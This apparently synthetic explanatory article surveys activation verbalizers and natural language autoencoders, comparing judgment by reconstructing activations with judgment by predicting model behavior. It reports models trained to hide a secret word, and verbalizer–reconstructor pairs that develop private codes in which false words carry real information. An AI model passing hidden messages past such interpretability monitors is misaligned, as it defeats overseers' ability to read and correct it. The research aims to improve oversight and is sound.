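# Testing activation verbalizations by whether they predict what the model does next

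## What activation verbalizers are and the two ways of judging them

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in activations, the vectors of numbers inside another language model, and writes ordinary sentences about them. The other model is called the target model, and the sentences are called a verbalization. Research groups at Google, Columbia University and UC Berkeley published early versions in 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was using one in its safety checks of Claude models before release. Verbalizers are appealing because they could reveal information that a model carries but never states in its replies, such as a secret word that its developers trained it to withhold. But a verbalizer can write a fluent, confident sentence about any vector, so fluency is not evidence that the sentence is right.

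### Layers, token positions and activations

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next token, the model turns every token so far into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer keeps one vector per token and revises it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the revision as a sum:

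vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately and often retrieves facts. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

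Each activation is therefore identified by its layer and token position. In the prompt "Train or taxi to the airport?", the layer 20 vector at "taxi" is one activation, and the layer 20 vector at the question mark is another. A 100-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 4,000 activations. The activation at the question mark has drawn on the whole question through attention, so it can carry information about far more than the punctuation mark.

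These numbers get their meaning from training, not from a code that someone designed, and in the residual stream a concept can lie along any direction, spread over many numbers at once. Researchers can read the model's input and output, but nobody can read the activation between them and check a verbalization the way a bilingual reader checks a translation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate." An older tool, the probe, partly avoids this problem. It is a small classifier that learns from many labelled activations to read a single property, such as positive or negative sentiment, but someone has to choose the property and collect the labels first.

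### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizer is the target model itself, with no further training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a text and saves one activation vector. If the vector is going into a different model, a mapping function converts it; otherwise it usually stays unchanged. The researcher then starts a second run on an unrelated inspection prompt that contains a placeholder token. At a chosen layer, the saved vector replaces the placeholder's own vector, and the run continues. One inspection prompt is a list of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". When the saved vector replaces the question mark's vector, the model continues the pattern and tends to output the word that the saved vector represents.

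Prompting with a list of names, each with a short description, produces longer text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a list on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The vector from layer 1 or 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 the output described a title of female sovereigns and queens consort, and at layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. Diana did not appear until layer 6, with the dates 1961–1997. The input was the same throughout, so text that merely described the input would not be expected to change like this, though some of the change may be due to the insertion layer, which moved in step with the source layer.

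It is less certain that the dates came from the vector. The layers that run after the patch also store facts, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that these layers can add information the vector did not contain. A vector that represented only "Diana" could lead to the same biography.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a plainer inspection prompt: a placeholder, followed by an instruction to repeat or summarize the message. In their experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat they repeated the placeholder five times and put the activation over all five at layer 3. They ran into the same surplus of text. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold the whole statement, or it may hold only "Mount Everest", with the rest following because such words usually do. Their remedy is a relevancy score for each token of the output:

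score = P(token | prompt, earlier output, activation) − P(token | prompt, earlier output)

A token that would have been about as likely without the activation scores near zero, and a reader can discount it.

Both methods insert a vector from one context into another, which never happens in the model's normal operation. Barez and colleagues consider this mismatch the key limitation of patching, since it can distort or lose some of the information in the vector.

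### Training on questions with known answers

Training a verbalizer to read activations reduces the mismatch, but training needs correct answers, and nobody has those for an arbitrary activation. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets them by giving the target model a known instruction, for example to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and saving its activations. Another language model, which is shown the instruction, writes a question and its answer. In this example, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer is that it does so with a sense of self-assured victory. The verbalizer then receives the activations at its own first layer, together with the question, and is trained to produce that answer. Some examples leave out the activations at the instruction's own tokens and include only those from the user's message, or from that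 message and the reply. The verbalizer then has to pick up the traces that the instruction left at these later positions.

An activation oracle is a verbalizer of this kind with broader training, meant to answer any question about any activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that names the source layer, then has one placeholder per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder they add the activation v to the oracle's own early-layer vector h:

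h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at comparable strength. Overwriting h, as Pan and colleagues did, made the vectors grow too large during training.

The oracles' training set had about a million examples from three sources. The first was Pan and colleagues' set of questions about instructions, and the second was seven classification datasets that Karvonen and colleagues turned into yes/no questions. For the third, they gave the oracle the activations from up to 20 tokens of ordinary text and had it predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples. Although all the training activations came from unmodified models, the oracles could also answer some questions about modified copies, including copies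 that would hint at a secret word but never state it. Karvonen and colleagues also report frequent wrong guesses. The training didn't teach the oracles to express doubt, so a guess reads like any other answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) names hallucination and vagueness as important faults of current oracles.

Trained methods scored much higher than untrained ones when *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the four methods on the same material. The test used texts of at most 64 tokens, with one activation from the end of each and two questions per text, one about the gist and one about a detail. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and 1 as a perfect score, the untrained methods averaged 0.027 (Patchscopes) and 0.120 (SelfIE), while the trained methods averaged 0.423 (an activation oracle) and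 0.475 (LatentQA). The gap is too wide to be explained by details of the set-up, even allowing for the fact that Zhao and colleagues were presenting a rival method. But every question was about the text the model had read, so someone with the text could have answered without any activation.

Two newer designs don't use question-and-answer labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train a verbalizer together with a reconstructor, which turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder compresses activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder must use those concepts to predict the upcoming text.

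### Rebuilding the vector and predicting the behavior

The goals of those two designs are also the two criteria for judging a verbalization produced by any method. A verbalization is good by the reconstruction criterion if a reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text alone. It is good by the simulatability criterion if it helps a simulator, who may be a person or another model, predict what the target model does. The usual measure of simulatability is uplift, the simulator's accuracy with the verbalization minus the accuracy without it, all else equal.

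An invented case shows how far the two can diverge. A user writes: "My flight leaves at 6:40 tomorrow morning. Train or taxi to the airport?" The target model is about to recommend the taxi. A verbalizer reads the activation above the final question mark and writes:

> End of a user's question in English about travel, with two options. The flight is too early for the first train.

Deleting the second sentence may barely affect the reconstructor, because the first sentence covers the language, the topic and the position at the end of a question, which could easily account for most of the vector. But a simulator who hasn't seen the conversation can then only guess between train and taxi. If we delete the first sentence instead, the simulator can still predict the taxi, but the reconstructor loses most of its material.

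Reconstruction is the more convenient criterion because it applies to any activation and needs no answer key, so laboratories can use it to train on any amount of text. A prediction test requires someone to choose a behavior first, and a verbalization that is useless for predicting one behavior may be valuable for predicting another. The advantage of a prediction test is that its score depends on what the target model did, which anyone can observe.

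### Four senses in which an explanation can be right

People who call a verbalization correct may mean that it is plausible, true of the input, true of the activation, or faithful to the computation that produces the model's behavior. Evidence for one of these can be very weak evidence for another.

A verbalization is plausible if a sensible reader would accept it. The sentence about the first train is plausible to anyone who has caught an early flight, but a verbalizer could write it from general knowledge without extracting anything from the activation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on plausibility with a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer might produce a confabulation, a fluent but false claim, by giving the wrong host or date for the ceremony, and a reader without the source would have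 no reason to object.

We can easily check whether a verbalization is true of the input by reading the prompt. The airport question offers two options, so that part of the verbalization is true of the input. "An award ceremony was held" would also be true of the Directors Guild text, though close to useless. But a true statement about the input may reveal nothing particular to the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that a verbalizer can recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own world knowledge.

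A verbalization is true of the activation if the vector really carries the information, whether or not the prompt contains it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to keep a word, such as "moon", secret. An oracle with no training on these copies named the exact word in 93% of cases when it read activations from replies in which the more cooperative copies gave hints. Hints can give a word away, but recovery stayed strong when those copies produced predetermined text with little or no clue in it. In those cases, a verbalization such as "The secret word is moon" was true of the activation even though the conversation never stated it.

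The same experiments show that a verbalization can leave out information the vector contains, so an omission doesn't show that the information is absent. On one group of cooperative copies, the original oracle found the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva had trained on copies with the same secret word found it only 35% of the time, although probes could still detect the word inside these oracles.

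Faithfulness, the most demanding of the four, requires that the target model use the information to produce the behavior. Bersia and Gaintseva used a probe to identify the secret word a copy held, even when the conversation was unrelated to the game. If the copy were answering an unrelated request, the verbalization "the secret word is moon" would be true of the activation but wouldn't explain the reply. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

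Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. Its first line ends in "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 would normally end the second with "rabbit". The NLA's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) included a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even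 number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, without changing anything about which number to give, raised the share of odd answers by more than a random vector did.

The sentence about the first train could pass every other check and still fail on faithfulness. Suppose the target model recommends a taxi to everyone, at any hour. The activation might well carry the fact that no train runs before 6:40, and a simulator who relied on the verbalization would correctly predict the taxi. But if the same user had a flight at noon, the simulator would wrongly predict that the model would recommend the train.

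## Judging an explanation by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses the reconstruction criterion as its training objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and other researchers have since trained or audited versions for open models. Most of this work suggests that a verbalization with a high reconstruction score nearly always identifies the activation it came from, but that many of its individual claims can be false.

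### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both parts start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation. The instruction contains a special token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding (the vector that normally enters the first layer) with a rescaled version of the activation. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a shorter copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It processes the verbalization, and a learned matrix and offset convert its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

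When the verbalizer and reconstructor are exact copies of the model, they do badly at first. The verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word's embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need at the cut to predict what comes next. For example, one text was a history of Korea's Joseon dynasty that stopped partway through the word "Joseon", and Claude's list included the need to finish the name. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's list.

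The verbalizer is first trained on guesses from another model, Claude, which was given the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully.

Reinforcement learning takes over from there. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several candidate texts for each activation h. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector ĥ, and the text earns a reward that rises as ĥ gets closer to h:

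reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

An update then makes the better texts in the group more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns, by ordinary regression, to predict the true activations from the new texts.

This reward does not favor readable or accurate English. The text stays legible because of the warm start and a separate penalty that discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the way it wrote right after that stage. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

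### What the score measures

Researchers usually report reconstruction fidelity as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Suppose that the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their rebuilt versions. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

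The FVE formula compares vectors, averaging over many activations and over every direction in each one, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true. A detail that shifts the activation only slightly, as the early flight might in the airport example, has little effect on the FVE.

Some information can't affect the score, even with an ideal reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) calls this an "information blind spot". It arises because the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the activations that fit the text. In an invented example, a text fits four equally likely activations, m + a, m − a, m + b and m − b, where a and b are different directions of equal length. The best guess is m. Adding a sentence that rules out the last two leaves both the average and the expected error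 unchanged, so it doesn't improve the verbalizer's expected score. The paper proposes a variant, Flow-NLA, whose feedback goes beyond a single best guess.

### The case for the score

Text that carried no information about the activation would give the reconstructor an FVE of about zero, so a score of 0.7 means that the verbalizations carry a good deal of information. They also help the reconstructor more than a copy of the input would. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, using a scale based on cosine similarity on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reconstructor scored 0.84 when given the NLA's verbalizations, but only 0.27 when given the original passage. It had been trained on text in the verbalizer's style, which explains part of the gap but, by Dingeto's estimate, not most of it.

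Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether better reconstruction goes with more informative text, using five evaluations in which they could anticipate what the activation should contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of them. The target model reads a transcript of about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. In some transcripts the square always marks the right answer, and in others it always marks a wrong one. The verbalization passes if it correctly reports whether the square marks the right answer.

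Scores on all five evaluations rose during training for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were modest. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so it had reached nearly all of its final score before reinforcement learning. It also had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations. The three target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but this result is a reason for caution about ranking NLAs of different models by FVE.

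Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model that simply read the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations. The evaluations can therefore show that one NLA, or one stage of training, conveys more than another, but not that an NLA conveys anything a reader of the transcript lacks.

Another worry is steganography, meaning that the verbalizer and the reconstructor could pass information through odd word choices that a human reader would never notice. To test for this, the researchers changed the wording of verbalizations and kept the meaning. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points cost only a little FVE, and the loss didn't grow over training. Compressing each verbalization to two or three sentences cost much more, as did removing its contradictions, but both of these edits delete content. Dingeto ran a similar check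 on the Qwen NLA:

| Change to the verbalization | Reconstruction score (Dingeto) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

If the explanations had relied on a code built on exact wording, paraphrasing them or substituting synonyms would have sharply lowered the reconstruction score. In these NLAs, the score depends mostly on what the English means. This is good evidence that the text is broadly about the activation, but it can still get most of the details wrong.

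### How much of the text is false

NLAs get many details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about its input and check them against the source. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the verbalizations of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA text for its themes and repeated claims and give little weight to any single statement.

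*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reruns the method on three open models and reports that confabulation rises as reconstruction improves. In Dingeto's tests, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen verbalization were false. Generating five versions and having a judge model pick the most truthful lowered this only to 69%, so few of the versions were accurate. These rates come from different models and different judges, and either difference may explain why confabulation stayed flat in some results and rose in others. If the reconstruction score rewarded accuracy, we would expect confabulation to fall as the score rises, but none of the measurements shows this.

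Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes an experiment that separates the two more sharply. Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with different warm starts. One learned from ordinary summaries and the other from implausible claims. By the end of training they had almost the same FVE, 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other. A judge model then rated how many of their claims were plausible, given the source text and general knowledge:

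| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible claims | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Training for reconstruction made the badly started NLA slightly more plausible, but it removed about two thirds of the ordinary one's plausible claims. The exact percentages depend on the judge, whose reliability is unknown, and the experiment used a single small model. But the judge's mistakes could hardly explain a tenfold difference in plausibility between two NLAs whose scores differ by 0.02.

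False text can rebuild a vector, and one reason could be that the last few words before the activation account for much of the score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no verbalization. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive positions. A verbalization can therefore score fairly well just by getting the final phrase right. A false claim can also help if the error is consistent. If a verbalizer always named the wrong Korean chronicle for passages about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to associate that name with Korean history.

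### Which claims the score depends on

Dingeto tested individual claims in the Qwen NLA's verbalizations. A second model replaced a specific claim with a different one, leaving the rest of the text alone, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text. If the score dropped by more than a set threshold, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it. Only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

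The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a version of the procedure recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be 7% or 8%, which is still small. The result also depends on careful editing. About a third of the edits by another judge model were invalid, mostly because they also changed surrounding material, and this made claims look grounded about seven times as often. The model Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

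Part of the problem is that a single activation may not contain the details a verbalizer describes. Probes could recover specific facts from single activations with only about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general gist. If a detail is missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs will make one up. Training does little to prevent this because the invented detail hardly affects the reconstruction.

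Dingeto found a different failure in a toy setting where the truth was known exactly. Small models learned to continue simple stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation was taken after the first three details, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror and then went on to paint. This text scored 0.94 out of 1. Changing one word at a time lowered the score by 0.10 for "market", 0.11 for "mirror" and 0.14 for "paint", all of which were false. Changing "Mia", the only true detail of the four, lowered it by only 0.01.

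The verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code, in which false words conveyed real information. Such codes developed in all five runs of the standard training. A reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's text depended on the coded words in only 8% to 23% of cases, compared with 53% to 89% for the original reconstructor. It still depended on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using the text.

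Nobody has found such codes on this scale in a full-sized NLA, and the paraphrase results above are evidence against them. The toy models had tiny vocabularies and rigid templates, which may make codes easier to form. But the experiment shows that the reconstruction objective alone can produce them. Dingeto also found that a person who deliberately edits a verbalization can insert false words while barely worsening the score.

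Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims didn't help. The verbalizer raised its reward by rearranging its sentences, but didn't improve on the independent test. Dingeto had more success by giving the target model extra training that keeps chosen content easy to read from its activations. In the toy setting, the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 44% of the context words named by a new verbalizer were correct, compared with 6% without the extra training. The method requires training the target model, so it can't help with a model whose weights are fixed. Most of the benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of any later training that leaves the extra part out.

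### Telling activations apart and telling truth from falsehood

Someone who uses verbalizations to oversee a model typically has to choose between two accounts of the same activation, for example that the user is asking about trademark law or about copyright. Training never requires the verbalizer to make this choice, because the reward only compares a rebuilt vector with one true activation. Denamganaï therefore predicted that NLAs would be good at identifying activations but poor at telling true accounts from similar false ones.

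The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 real conversations with chatbots. A human reader would have been too slow for the number of comparisons, so Denamganaï used the NLA's reconstructor instead. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closer to the real activation won. This favors the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader could not interpret.

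The identification test compared each conversation's own verbalization with eight from other conversations, and its own scored higher in all 320 comparisons. For the harder test, another model rewrote the verbalization to change a single claim while keeping nearly all of the wording. The original scored higher than the rewrite 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is not clearly better than chance. Results were similar for rewrites that changed two or four claims, with the original scoring higher between 56% and 64% of the time overall.

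The geometry explains why one false word makes so little difference. The rebuilt vector was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word turned it by about 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

which is an increase of 0.06 degrees. This matches the average increase that Denamganaï measured for verbalizations with one false claim. In one of them, "trademark" had become "copyright" and everything else was identical. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much. By this measure, a true account in slightly different words is a worse description than a false account in the same words.

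A private code could in principle have produced this result, since an outside model wrote the false versions and might not have preserved the code. Denamganaï checked this by having the same model reword the verbalizations without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% of the way to where another conversation's verbalization would put it. But 5% of the rewordings moved it more than a quarter of the way, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

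The 60.2% figure may understate the NLA's performance. Denamganaï had no independent source of true accounts, so he assumed that the original verbalization was true. NLAs often confabulate, so some of the original claims were probably false too. In those cases both claims were false, and even a perfect judge would score near 50%. A fairer test would use only original claims that someone had checked against the conversation. This objection doesn't affect the small angles, which show that the score barely responds to one-word changes of any kind.

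The perfect identification score is also less impressive than it looks, because a rough summary of each conversation is enough to tell forty unrelated ones apart. Chalnev independently invented a similar method. Denamganaï reports that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not as proof that the descriptions were good.

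### Why identifying a state is not describing it

These experiments all concern claims that someone can check against the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more general argument, which also covers claims about what the model is doing. It can be set out in steps:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on the distance between the rebuilt vector and the original.
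2. To make that distance small, a text has to pick out the right activation. It doesn't have to state what the activation does in the target model.
3. A clause about what the activation does can therefore change the score only by moving the rebuilt vector, and a false clause may move it to the same place as a true one.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
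5. A high score is therefore no proof that an explanation is faithful.

Their example is a verbalization that makes two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed vector. Yet these versions give a reader very different ideas of what the model is doing.

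Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their analysis suggested that it first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. The phrases "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how Texas came into the answer. If a reconstructor recovered Texas equally well from both, they would receive equal scores.

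The argument is sound, but it shows only that a high score and a false description can occur together. Defenders of the method can reply that they usually won't, because a description has to draw on what is in the activation, and true statements are the most reliable way to do that. Two results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this reply. Deleting single true claims from verbalizations hurt the reconstruction more than deleting single false ones, and in steering experiments, edits to a verbalization, passed through the reconstructor, could change what the target model does. On this view, the score is an imperfect but broadly accurate signal, and researchers can check the important claims by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies.

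Šekrst and Geld respond to both pieces of evidence. In the deletion experiment, removing false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims. Closeness to the subject would explain this order, and removing true claims may hurt most only because they tend to be closest to the subject. Every deleted claim was also about the input text, so the experiment doesn't test claims about the model's purposes. On steering, they accept that a word like "penalty" moves the rebuilt vector to a place that affects the model. But the evidence for this came from the model's output, and the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description that led to the same place.

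The evidence so far supports the defenders' claims about themes and the critics' claims about details. The deletion effect was real on average, but so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. Neither side has measured an error rate for statements about a model's motives or plans. These statements matter most in a safety investigation, where Šekrst and Geld point out that they are also hardest to confirm by other methods, because a deployed model has no known correct answers to check them against. They suggest that researchers list such statements separately from text that only identifies the activation, and mark them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

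### Longer training and rewards for accuracy

An NLA does not always become more useful as its reconstruction score rises. Bazzani and Mossing followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, using four designs with three runs of each. Scores on every evaluation improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, verbalizations kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to withhold, but scores for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat. Scores on two other evaluations fell, although the reconstruction reward was still improving.

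One of the two tests used prose from between 1700 and 1920, and a judge model had to work out a passage's period from the verbalizations alone. In the other, the target model answered competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, and the judge checked whether the verbalization mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because a verbalization has a limited length, details that help to rebuild the vector may push out details that would help an auditor as training goes on. They haven't tested this explanation directly. But their comparison follows the same NLAs over time, so differences between target models can't be the cause. The comparison also gives a practical reason not to choose a stopping point by FVE alone.

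After the 500 rounds, they also trained one of the designs for 50 more with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 set this reward by comparing each verbalization with the source text and with four continuations that the target model might write. True and specific claims raised the reward, and false ones lowered it. Claims that Claude couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, had no effect. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. Results on most other evaluations held steady, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

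An earlier experiment that applied an accuracy reward from the beginning worked less well. The verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly because it became vague. For example, one source text was an announcement by a university's Korean Language Program, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the accuracy reward called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is correct but could describe many other announcements.

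## Choosing which behavior to predict and how to score the prediction

A vague but accurate verbalization may be enough to predict some behaviors but not others. "Academic event or presentation announcement" is enough to predict that a date will probably follow, but not which university is hosting. A prediction test therefore starts with choosing a behavior, and that choice largely determines what a good score means.

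### Five prediction targets

The airport question from earlier ("My flight leaves at 6:40 tomorrow morning. Train or taxi to the airport?") can illustrate five possible targets, from roughly the easiest to the hardest:

| Target | Question for the simulator |
|---|---|
| Next token | What is the first word of the reply? |
| Rest of the answer | Will the reply recommend the train or the taxi? |
| Answer to a new input | What will the model recommend to a user with a noon flight and three suitcases? |
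| Effect of editing the prompt | Would the recommendation change if "6:40 tomorrow morning" became "noon tomorrow"? |
| Effect of changing the activation | Would it change if we replaced the vector at the question mark with the one from the noon version? |

NLAs often predict the next token well, partly because their warm start trains them on guesses about what comes next. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, and applied it at paragraph breaks in 289 correct solutions. When the next paragraph began with "Wait", 43.6% of the verbalizations contained that word, compared with 1.7% when the next paragraph showed no sign of doubt. Success on this test shows that the verbalizer can extract what the model is about to write, but the model's own output probabilities give the same forecast more precisely.

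Predicting the rest of the answer requires information about text further ahead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's text mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so a reader could have predicted the switch. Correct predictions of this kind show that the activation carries information about a later outcome, but they don't show why the outcome occurs. A verbalization can also succeed just by naming the answer, which needs a separate correction.

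*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator first sees an input with the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. To help with the second task, the explanation has to do more than repeat the original answer. It has to convey something that also applies to the changed input, such as "the model recommends a taxi when the first train is too late".

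The new input has to be close to the old one, but not trivially so. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with distant inputs. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill then mostly tests whether the simulator can guess the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Inserting random words keeps the new input close to the old one but produces text that nobody would write. The paper instead uses pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differ in at most two features. Even with well-chosen inputs, correct predictions don't prove that the model follows the rule in the explanation, because a different rule might give the same answers on every input in the test. Wrong predictions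 don't prove that a verbalization is inaccurate either, because it describes one activation from one input, and that activation may contain nothing about other cases.

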